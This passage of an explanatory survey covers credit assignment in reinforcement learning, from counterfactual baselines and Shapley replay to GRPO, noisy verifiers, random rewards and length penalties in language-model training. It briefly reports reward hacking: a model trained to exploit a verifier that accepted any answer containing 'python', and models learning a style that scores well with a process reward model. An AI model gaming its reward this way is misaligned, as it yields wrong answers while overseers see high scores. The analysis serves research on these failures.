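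To prevent such leaks, Mesnard and colleagues train two networks against each other. One produces a Φ that predicts the return. The other predicts the agent's action from Φ, and the first network's loss includes a penalty whenever this prediction is better than the policy's own probabilities. They also show that Φ can depend on the action if the baseline is multiplied by π(a|s)/P(a|s, Φ), but this correction can add noise.

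In a one-step task with a random component in the reward, the noise generally didn't affect their method, while ordinary policy gradient deteriorated badly. With very little noise, their method did worse than usual because Φ still leaked some information and the baseline attributed part of the agent's own success to luck. Weakening the penalty made this much worse.

Mesnard and colleagues also used a version of the key-to-door task in which the apples in each episode are randomly either all worth 1 or all worth 10. An ordinary actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. The new method learned far sooner and beat both versions of Hindsight Credit Assignment. When apples were always worth 1, the actor-critic solved the task and the new method matched it, but both versions of Hindsight Credit Assignment struggled, which Mesnard and colleagues attribute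 to errors in those methods' classifiers.

### Dividing a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, make the division between skill and luck exact. They treat the randomness of the environment as the choices of a second player, nature, and give nature an advantage function of its own:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − average of V over the states that could have followed

The return of any episode is then

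G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ × [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

The first term is the expected return at the start, the A terms are the effects of the agent's actions, and the B terms are luck. With no discounting, a success after opening the test file breaks down as 1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4. A success without opening it breaks down as 1 = 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.6, so the agent needed more luck. For the score file, the breakdown is 1 = 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 whether or not the agent read it.

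Pan and Schölkopf estimate these terms by fitting them to recorded returns, which can come from a different policy. The skill terms must average zero over the policy's actions, and the luck terms must average zero over the possible next states. The second condition requires a model of how likely each next state is, which they approximate with a neural network. In a deterministic environment there is no luck, so the model is unnecessary.

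Errors in this model make luck look like skill. If the model estimates the chance of success after reading the score file at 0.4 when the true chance is 0.5, successes after reading look luckier than they were. To compensate, the fitted value of reading ends up 0.1 below that of not reading. An overestimate of the same size would make reading look useful.

### Replaying the episode with different actions

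A more direct approach is to replay an episode with different actions. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) do this in a simulator, replacing some of the actions with new samples from the policy and comparing the returns.

The algorithm divides the difference in return among the actions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. An action's credit is how much the return falls when that action is replaced, averaged over every possible order of replacing all the actions one at a time. The credits add up to the difference between the original return and the return with every action replaced. The algorithm samples a few sets of replacements, since 100 actions have far too many orders to try.

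The replay keeps the original random events wherever the state and action match the recording, so if noise after step 1 added 10 to both returns, it cancels in the comparison. Where the state or action differs, the simulator draws new ones.

Because of this last rule, records can affect credit here too. If reading the score file leaves the state unchanged, replacing the reading changes nothing else and the credit is zero. If the state includes a log entry for the reading, replacing the reading changes the state in the replay, so the simulator draws a new result for the task. The reading then gets credit for the difference between two random draws. The paper's guarantee of zero credit covers only actions that never change the outcome in these replays, and an action that triggers a new draw can change it.

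The table shows how the logit changes after one episode in which the agent reads the file and succeeds, for p = q = 0.5, a step size of 1 and exact models. The last row uses the average Shapley credit instead of the return.

| Method | No record of the reading | Later state records the reading |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline of q | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| State-conditional hindsight | 0 | +0.5 |
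| COCOA with u as the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual Shapley | 0 | +0.125 |

### The skill-or-luck task

Li and colleagues combined their credits with PPO and compared the result with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and eight other credit assignment methods. In their main task, the first of 100 actions leads to either a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines a reward of similar size, whatever the agent does. The agent does best by choosing the skill branch and then the correct last action, and the actions in between have no effect. They ran each method 50 times for up to 3,000 episodes, and a run succeeded if the agent chose correctly more than 90% of the time for 200 episodes in a row.

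Without added noise, several other methods matched or beat the new method, which used only one replay per episode and so had some sampling error. State-conditional hindsight failed because both branches end in the same observation. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, the new method did best. All the others got worse, and PPO and REINFORCE failed.

In a simpler task, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise was stronger, with a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs, the new method always succeeded, while REINFORCE succeeded about 58% of the time and PPO 5%. These conditions favour the new method because nearly every action is irrelevant and the shared noise cancels in the replay. Li and colleagues expect little benefit when rewards are frequent or immediate, or when the environment is deterministic.

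They also tried chains of up to 25 steps in which every action matters and each step offers a tempting shortcut. Every run began with one recorded success. Only the new method still worked on chains longer than about ten steps, but it needed a second component that replays the episodes with the largest credits. It used fewer episodes than the other methods but more simulation in total, with 16 replays for each episode.

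The method can save computation by using a critic to estimate the rest of a replay, but the critic's errors then enter the credits. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the resulting bias is proven to be at most about 1.7 times the critic's largest error. This bound still allows an action whose true credit is zero to receive a credit larger than that error. Running each replay to the end avoids this bias. Either way, the simulator must be able to return to earlier states, much as Zhang's definition of causal credit requires. All the training experiments used small problems with such simulators, and Li and colleagues leave Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

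## Language models: one reward for a whole response

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. To train models to reason, developers often use problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program, or verifier, gives a finished response a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

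According to Zhang, a response to an easy maths problem has about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on a hard competition. The usual training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives every token in a response the same credit.

### How GRPO scores a response

For each problem, GRPO samples a group of responses and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

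Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the response gets this advantage. The group mean serves as the baseline, so developers don't need to train a critic.

Suppose a problem asks for the price of 12 pens, sold in packs of three at £2 a pack, and the model writes four responses. The first reads: "My score depends on this answer. Twelve pens make four packs. Four packs cost £8." The other three multiply 12 by £2 and answer £24. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43:

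| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the others | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The decisive step is working out that twelve pens make four packs. The tokens in that step get an advantage of 1.73, and so do the tokens in "My score depends on this answer", which did nothing to solve the problem.

An update may reinforce the useless sentence more than the decisive step, because it raises the logits of unlikely tokens more. A model that usually finds the decisive step but rarely mentions its score would then mainly learn to mention its score. If each token had its own logit, a step size of 1 would raise the logit of a token with probability 0.9 by 1.73 × 0.1 = 0.17, and that of a token with probability 0.2 by 1.73 × 0.8 = 1.39.

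As under REINFORCE, this accidental credit averages zero. If the sentence has no effect on success, a response containing it is the one that succeeds in a quarter of such groups, so its average credit is 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58 = 0. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which would bias some baselines, but here it only shrinks the difference between that reward and the other responses' mean by a constant factor (¾ for a group of four).

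Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If one response in 16 succeeds, each of its tokens gets an advantage of 3.87, about four times what it would get from subtracting the mean alone. An irrelevant sentence therefore gets the most accidental credit when it appears in a lucky success on a hard problem. If all the responses succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

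The comparison within the group still helps. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) found that training on raw rewards without this comparison was unstable, even for larger models that started out strong.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier can reject a correct answer because it is written as "0.5" instead of "1/2", or accept a wrong program because the tests are too weak. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models these errors with two rates. The false positive rate is the chance that a wrong response gets a reward of 1, and the false negative rate is the chance that a correct response gets 0.

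With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, right responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The difference is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate = 0.7

Subtracting the group mean in GRPO removes the 0.1 of expected reward that correct and incorrect responses share. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average learning signal is therefore 70% of what a perfect verifier would give. When J = 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards on average than correct ones.

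Models can learn from surprisingly noisy rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowered J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of maths problems, compared with 76% when trained on clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, so J alone does not predict the result.

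Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In another study in the review, a verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the trained model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. GRPO assigned credit correctly, because writing "python" did raise the reward. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

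Cai and colleagues' formula for an unbiased reward has no effect if it is applied before GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, because those steps undo the correction. With the error rates above, the formula turns a 1 into (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a 0 into −0.1/0.7 = −0.14, but if one response in four succeeds, the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. They therefore apply their corrections after those steps. These corrections adjust the score of the whole response, so the useless sentence still gets the same credit as the decisive step.

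### Rewarding responses at random

A reward that doesn't depend on the response is the extreme case of verifier noise, with J = 0. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each response a reward of 1 with probability ½, regardless of its content. Every action was therefore reward-irrelevant, and the exact gradient was zero.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with 16 responses per problem. Before training it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Its accuracy rose under every reward they tried, including these four:

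| Responses that earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching a wrong answer the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers may have helped because many were close to the right ones, and because a response had to present its answer properly to match. Neither reason applies to random rewards. Even if most of the randomly rewarded responses happened to be right, that would not explain the improvement, because most of the penalised responses would have been right too.

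Changing the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 gave similar gains at different speeds. At 0.001, on average about one of the 64 groups in each step contained any reward. The model did not change when the probability was zero.

The gains did not generalise well. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly stayed level or got worse under random rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data was collected, rewards other than the true one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

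Shao and colleagues found that the model's style changed too. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote out the supposed output as well. Training with random rewards raised this share to 95.6%. Before training, responses with code were right about 61% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for those without (the paper gives figures between 28% and 35%).

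Random rewards encouraged the model to write code, which seems to have caused some of the improvement. When the researchers made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Encouraging code therefore helps only a model that is already good at solving problems with it.

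### How clipping might favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues blame clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that comes from PPO. GRPO usually makes several updates with each batch of responses, so the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old policy moves away from 1. With the usual limit of 0.2, clipping cancels any update that would raise the token's probability further once the ratio exceeds 1.2, or lower it further once the ratio falls below 0.8.

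Suppose earlier updates have raised a token's probability from 0.02 under the old policy to 0.025, a ratio of 1.25. Clipping blocks the update if the response happened to get a positive advantage, but a negative advantage still lowers the token's probability. The two cases would cancel on average without clipping, but with it only the reduction remains.

Clipping can't cancel an increase for a token with an old probability of 0.85, because the new probability would first have to reach 1.02. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping limits how much unlikely tokens can gain in probability but lets likely tokens become more likely. For this model, the likely tokens included those that begin a Python program.

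The example makes the bias look larger than it is, because clipping also limits how far the probabilities of unlikely tokens fall. If the token at 0.02 falls below 0.016, clipping cancels further reductions and the average update raises it again. Clipping mostly pulls probabilities back towards the old policy. The bias arises because the upper limit is closer to the starting point than the lower limit is (0.19 above versus 0.23 below, in logits), so a random drift tends to reach the upper limit first.

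Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping. In one version they deleted it from the code. In two others they changed the batch sizes so that GRPO made only one update per batch. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that clipping has no effect at the first update, even if it is switched on, because the old and current policies are identical and every ratio is 1.

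None of these versions gave a reliable improvement or the same increase in code. This is consistent with the clipping explanation, but the tests do not isolate clipping as the cause because the versions differed in other ways. Removing clipping made training erratic, and some runs improved considerably by chance. The versions with one update per batch made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change the model.

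### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered another explanation for the higher scores. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none. Much of MATH-500 was probably in Qwen's training data, so random rewards might have helped it recall answers.

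To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

Some of the original gain may also have come from the model adjusting to the test's format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much higher before training if they left out the chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking. Training largely brought the score with the template up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly looked at seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than standard evaluations did, which made their gains look larger.

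The memorisation and clipping explanations are compatible. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthened tokens that were already likely, and that on MATH-500 these tokens led to memorised answers. Their arithmetic test shows that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general, but not that every gain on MATH-500 came from memory, because the arithmetic problems also differ from those in MATH-500 in kind and difficulty.

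*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the mechanism inside the model and reported that training activated memorised shortcuts. However, the study classed questions as leaked if the model's answers changed from wrong to right during training. This assumes part of what it set out to explain, since better use of code would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

### Do the gains depend on clipping?

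Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on random rewards with four algorithms. With GRPO, accuracy rose considerably in one run and fell in another that differed only in its random seed. PPO also changed the model's performance. Accuracy stayed steady under RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses and has no clipping, and under REBEL, which approximates natural policy gradient. Both algorithms improved the model when the rewards were correct.

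In a further experiment without language, an agent chose repeatedly between two options with the same average reward, like the choice of whether to read the score file. REINFORCE showed no systematic preference, but GRPO favoured whichever option was already more likely.

Chen, Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the language model in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They repeated the experiment several times with settings based on those of Shao and colleagues. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective was, on average, at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

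That calculation compares absolute sizes, so it does not rule out a bias. Under random rewards the unclipped part averages zero, but a small push that always points the same way adds up. A steady push one-seventeenth the size of the noise would overtake it after about 290 (17²) independent updates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation.

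Chen and colleagues found that clipping changes the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible responses. Entropy fell steadily with clipping, making the model more predictable, but could rise without it. Accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and in some without, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains, though it could still strengthen a habit the model already has.

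They also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, improved early in training on a harder set of problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

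Chen and colleagues argue that these results rule out memorisation as the explanation. The Llama result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they also say both the original Llama model and the model it imitated show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. The small Qwen model's result suggests only that training on the test is not enough to produce a gain.

Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards. In a group of 16 with c right responses, they measure how much advantage the right responses lose when random rewards replace correct ones. The average loss is c(16 − c)/16, which is 4 when half the responses are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is all the advantage that correct rewards would have given the right responses, so random rewards leave them with none on average. The calculation can explain why training is steadier for strong models, since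 the variation is also smaller, but not why their accuracy rises.

When Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, they kept clipping as their explanation for the gains and added that the gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still considered it an open question what caused the gains. They listed clipping, memorisation and model strength as competing explanations, and noted that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

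### What random rewards show about spurious credit

The dispute is mostly about why test scores rose. On any of these accounts, code-writing grew from 65% to over 90% of responses in Shao and colleagues' runs without increasing the reward, which was decided by chance. Writing code may still have helped the model answer questions.

The explanations differ on how predictable such habits are. If the habits come only from sampling noise, another run might strengthen a different habit or weaken the same one, as in the score-file example. If clipping or some other feature of the algorithm favours likely tokens, most runs will strengthen whatever the model already tended to do. In that case, finding the same habit in several independently trained copies of a model would not show that the habit had been useful.

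The effect may be weaker with real rewards. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, code also became more common at first, but then declined as the model's answers in plain language improved. This correction depended on an alternative working better, so it could not remove a harmless opening sentence, since responses with and without it would earn the same reward.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control in other experiments. If a habit grows just as much in a copy trained on random rewards, the true reward isn't needed to explain it. The true reward may still have contributed, though. Code-writing, for example, grew under random rewards but also had a real advantage under true ones.

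### Resampling from the middle of a response

To give the useless sentence less credit than the decisive step, an algorithm needs some evidence from inside the response. The most direct way to get it is to stop partway, let the model write several new continuations from that point, and measure the share that succeed. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, uses this share in place of PPO's critic.

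In the pen example, suppose two of eight continuations succeed from the start of the response, and two of eight succeed after "My score depends on this answer". The estimated chance of success is 0.25 both times, so that sentence gets no credit. If all eight succeed after "Twelve pens make four packs", that step gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

This works only if the algorithm compares the estimates before and after each sentence. Zhang's formula for VinePPO instead subtracts the estimate made before a token from the final reward. The useless sentence and the decisive step would then both begin with an advantage of 0.75, and only the last sentence, after the decisive step, would get zero. Resampling makes the baseline more accurate here, but actions before a surprise still get accidental credit.

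The estimates are also noisy. With eight continuations at each point and a true success rate of 0.25, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.22 even when the sentence between them has no effect on the success rate. Reducing this to 0.05 would take 150 continuations at each point.

Zhang reports that VinePPO improved on PPO on two standard sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. The number of extra continuations VinePPO needs is the number per point multiplied by the number of points. Eight at every token of a 500-token response would make 4,000, and a 23,000-token response would need 184,000. Segment Policy Optimization (SPO) needs fewer because it resamples only where the reasoning moves from one part of the problem to another.

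Restarting a response by feeding the same text back into the model does not exactly resume the original computation, and the difference can add noise to the credit. Zhang suggests repeating continuations that should be identical to measure how much they vary.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model learns to score the steps of a solution. To create its training data, a method called Math-Shepherd samples continuations after each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. The trained model can score new responses without resampling, but it may score them wrongly.

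An algorithm that adds up the scores of individual steps can reward useless sentences. Suppose a solution has three steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, where the last contains a serious mistake. The total is 1.9. Adding four harmless filler sentences, each scored 0.9, raises it to 5.5. A method called PURE instead uses the lowest score among the remaining steps, which stays at 0.1 however much filler the model adds.

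SPRO does not use a separate reward model. Zhang says it removes a step and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. Removing the sentence "My score depends on this answer" should not change that chance, so the sentence gets no credit. However, the method can miss useful steps. If a response states the same necessary fact twice, removing either statement may make no difference, in which case neither gets credit. SPRO reportedly trained 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO.

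A scoring model can add spurious credit if it scores a sentence highly for the wrong reasons. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 43% of the reward gained by training against a process reward model disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses. The training had partly taught the language model to write in a style that scored well. In another, using a process reward model as the only reward cut accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%.

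A safer method in the same review keeps the verifier and uses the process reward model only when every response in a group fails, because GRPO would otherwise get no training signal from that group. With this method, the developers avoided the exploitation they saw when the process reward model supplied the whole reward.

### Credit for an agent's turns

The problem grows when a language model acts as an agent, for example by searching websites or editing and testing software. Each turn consists of a response from the model and a reply from its environment. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, an agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the agent ruins the task with a bad command on the third turn, GRPO penalizes the dozens of sensible commands that follow just as much. Zhang also cites researchers who attribute some agents' repetitive behaviour to this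 coarse credit assignment.

Turn-level methods first estimate how much each turn contributed. ArCHer does this with a critic trained by temporal-difference learning across turns. In the ArCHer paper's experiments, it learned effective policies for multi-turn tasks, while PPO with one reward per episode did not. The critic is another large model to train, and its estimates may be biased.

Resampling is harder for agents than for a single written answer, because developers must restore the websites, files and programs the agent was using as well as the text. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined in detail, 19 were designed to deal with limited opportunities to replay an episode, and 32 with the difficulty of checking intermediate actions.

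Hindsight methods avoid replaying the episode. HCAPO adds a step to GRPO in which a language model reassesses earlier actions using the outcome. This can in principle give a decisive command more credit than a pointless one in the same successful episode. C3 and CCPO instead estimate what would have happened without a particular turn.

A transcript records all the agent's actions, so using it can reintroduce accidental credit, as the access log did. To avoid this, the method has to determine whether reading the score file made success more likely, not just whether the agent read it. A language model can only estimate this. Checking its estimates against real continuations, even for a sample of episodes, requires some of the work that hindsight was meant to save.

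## Why irrelevant behaviour persists after training

An agent may learn a useless habit from noise, a faulty critic or another task. If the habit does not affect the return, the average update to it is zero however strong it has become, so later training does not systematically remove it.

### Small costs work slowly

Suppose each reading of the score file costs the agent c, perhaps because it takes an extra step that carries a penalty. The expected return is now q − c × p, and with a step size of 1 the average change in the logit per episode is

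−c × p(1 − p)

Reading slightly lowers the return, so it is no longer strictly reward-irrelevant. But the correction is about 25 times slower at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. With c = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the average update would take about 108,000 episodes to lower the reading rate from 0.99 to 0.5, with 88% of that time spent getting from 0.99 to 0.9.

Random successes and failures also make it harder for training to remove a behaviour that slightly lowers reward. For example, a behaviour might lower expected reward by 1% of the reward for success, in a task where the agent succeeds half the time (q = 0.5). With a baseline, the noise in the policy-gradient update equals the average correction at a batch size of about 10,000 when the behaviour's probability p is 0.5, and about 250,000 when p is 0.99.

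If the policy shares parameters between actions, a habit may keep growing even when it lowers the reward. In an earlier example, an agent read its score file more often because reading a useful test file raised w, a parameter for opening files in general. At first this adds 0.05 per episode to the score-file logit. If each reading of the score file lowers the reward by c, that subtracts 0.5 × c from the logit, half through w and half through the score file's own parameter. So the agent initially reads the score file more often unless c is greater than 0.1, which is half the benefit of reading the tests. If c is smaller, the habit weakens only later, when the agent reads the tests nearly every time and w has almost stopped rising.

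GRPO can train away a behaviour that carries a small penalty much faster, but only on problems the model has mastered. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are right and only one skips the score file. That response gets a reward of 1 and the others get 1 − c, where c is the penalty for reading the file. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels c, so the response that skipped the file gets an advantage of 3.87 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.01. If the model reads the file in 99% of responses, about 15% of groups would contain at least one response that skips it. When a group mixes right and wrong answers, most of the standard deviation comes from the difference in their rewards, so the penalty has little effect. GRPO amplifies a small accidental bonus in the same way.

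A step cost has no effect on habits that take no extra steps. For example, if the two corners where agents waited in the *Invest* game are equally far away, it penalises going to either corner by the same amount.

### Length penalties

For language models, the step penalty is usually based on response length. At 0.0001 per token, a seven-token sentence such as "My score depends on this answer" would reduce the reward by about 0.0007.

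Much of what reasoning models write seems open to such pressure. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a response raised the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Most steps raised it little or not at all, and only 4% scored above 0.5 on their measure.

One objection to penalising the length of a whole response is that the penalty cannot distinguish necessary steps from redundant ones. This is true within a single response, but over many responses their effects differ. Omitting a useless sentence only saves tokens, while omitting a decisive step usually loses the reward as well.

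Their own method, SWAP, puts most of the penalty on the steps that contributed least. It applies the penalty only to responses longer than the median right response to the same problem, so harder problems get a larger allowance. The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No length training | 8,283 | 64.2% |
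| L1-Max, a fixed limit on length | 3,270 | 59.0% |
| Laser-D, an adaptive target for the whole response | 4,573 | 66.7% |
| SWAP | 4,072 | 66.8% |

About half the text was unnecessary for accuracy, although the shorter responses may partly make the same points in fewer words. L1-Max lost five points of accuracy, so a blunt penalty can also remove useful reasoning. Laser-D did almost as well as SWAP without scoring individual steps. SWAP's lead was clearer with a smaller model, where it cut the average response from 9,775 tokens to 3,486 while accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%.

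### Entropy bonuses and reference models

Developers often add two other terms to the training objective. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. A reference-model penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from an earlier model, usually the one that training started from. This penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A coefficient β sets the strength of each term.

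For the choice of whether to read the score file, differentiating these terms gives the following average changes in the logit θ, where θ₀ is the reference model's logit:

| Pressure | Average change in the logit | Reading rate it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of c per reading | −c × p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Penalty of c per token, when reading adds n tokens | −c × n × p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Entropy bonus | −β × θ × p(1 − p) | 0.5 |
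| Reference-model penalty | −β × (θ − θ₀) × p(1 − p) | The reference model's rate |

All four contain the factor p(1 − p), so they all weaken near certainty.

An entropy bonus keeps a behaviour that doesn't affect reward from becoming fixed, but it also keeps the behaviour from disappearing. It pushes the probability of reading the file toward 50%, whether that probability starts at 99% or 1%. If each reading lowers the return by c, the policy settles at θ = −c/β, where θ is the log-odds of reading and β is the entropy coefficient. With c and β both at 0.01, the agent still reads the file in 27% of episodes.

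A reference-model penalty tends to undo habits that arose during reinforcement learning. Suppose reading incurs no reward penalty, the reference rate is 0.5 and q = 0.5. With a baseline, α = 0.1 and β = 0.04, the logit's standard deviation levels off at about 0.6 instead of growing indefinitely. Logits one standard deviation below and above the mean correspond to reading rates of about 0.35 and 0.65.

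The same penalty limits how far training can reduce habits that the reference model already had. When reading lowers the reward by c, training settles at θ = θ₀ − c/β. At c = 0.01 and β = 0.04, a habit with a reference rate of 90% falls only to 87.5%, however long training lasts. This matters for language models, which begin reinforcement learning with many habits, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code.

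### Habits that work only on the usual path

Penalties correct behaviour that lowers the return during training, but some habits are harmless in training and fail only when circumstances change. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) attributes such habits to policy confounding, a correlation between observations and reward that exists only because the agent follows its usual policy.

In the Key2Door task, an agent has to pick up a key near the start of a corridor and open a door at the far end. It can see where it is but not whether it has the key, so it has to remember. During training it always starts at the left end. Once it has learned the shortest route, it always picks up the key on the way, so its location alone shows that it has the key. A neural network can then ignore the past without losing any reward. Trained agents that were started near the door behaved as if they already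 had the key.

Suau and colleagues define policy confounding by comparing observation with intervention. On the agent's usual route, standing by the door predicts a reward for moving on. If an experimenter places the agent there, the same observation no longer predicts the reward, because the agent may not have the key. The agent's experience contains no such cases, so more training on the same route cannot reveal the difference.

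Policy confounding could also make a useless action hard to remove. Suppose an agent always runs its tests, then opens its score file, then submits its work. Because the file is open only after the tests have run, the policy may come to submit only when the file is open. Blocking the file would then lower the reward, even though nothing in it helps with the task. A removal test, like the one at the end of the opening section, should therefore include some retraining without the action before anyone concludes that the action was useful.

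One study compared PPO, which learns only from its current policy's episodes, with DQN, which also replays old ones. It averaged results over ten runs in Key2Door and two other small grid worlds. PPO agents at first improved in both the training and the altered versions of the tasks, then got worse in the altered versions as they settled on one route. DQN kept performing optimally in both, because its stored experience included other routes.

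In the Frozen T-Maze, a signal at the start shows which of two exits gives a reward, and the agent can rely on its route instead of remembering the signal. In an altered version, patches of ice push the agent onto the other route. DQN coped with this change when it kept its last 100,000 experiences, but its performance deteriorated when it kept only 10,000. Making it act at random 10% of the time restored its performance even with only 10,000 stored.

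PPO explores under an entropy bonus rather than at a fixed rate of random action. This makes the amount of exploration hard to control, so 20% of its actions were replaced with random ones. The change prevented the deterioration in the Frozen T-Maze but was not enough in Key2Door.

### Advantages can break a habit

A baseline may help against policy confounding as well as noise. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The agent starts at location 2 and must go left for the key, then right to the door at location 6. It receives a reward of 1 for opening the door with the key, 0 for reaching the door without it, and −0.01 for each step. The agent has all the information it needs, but it can still learn to ignore whether it has the key and rely on its location.

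Suau's scaling theorem describes what happens when the critic sees only part of the state, written Φ(s), such as the location. The advantage of action a in the full state s is then

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃]

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state-action pair occurs among all pairs that look the same to the critic, and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs in that group. The first factor shrinks the advantage of a very common pair and leaves that of a rare one almost unchanged.

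Suau calculated the values for moving right at location 6 under policies that choose the best action with different probabilities:

| Probability of the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Q with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

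An algorithm that weights updates by Q-values strengthens "move right at location 6" by the full Q-value each time the agent takes that action, and the agent nearly always has the key when it does. Because the network shares weights between situations with and without the key, moving right without the key also becomes more likely. If the algorithm uses advantages instead, the common update shrinks to almost nothing as the policy settles, while the rare failure still produces a large correction.

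The exact gradient is the same for both methods, but they differ in practice because a batch may contain no example of an agent at the door without the key. Nothing in that batch then offsets the large Q-value updates.

Suau trained agents with REINFORCE and PPO in the three grid worlds, using either advantages or Q-values, and averaged the results over 10 seeds. Both the advantage agents and the Q-value agents did well in the training versions, but in the altered versions the advantage agents did well and the Q-value agents did poorly. In Key2Door, Suau compared each policy's action probabilities with and without the key and found that the Q-value agents' choices depended on it much less than the advantage agents' did. Larger batches improved the Q-value agents in Key2Door and the Diversion task but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

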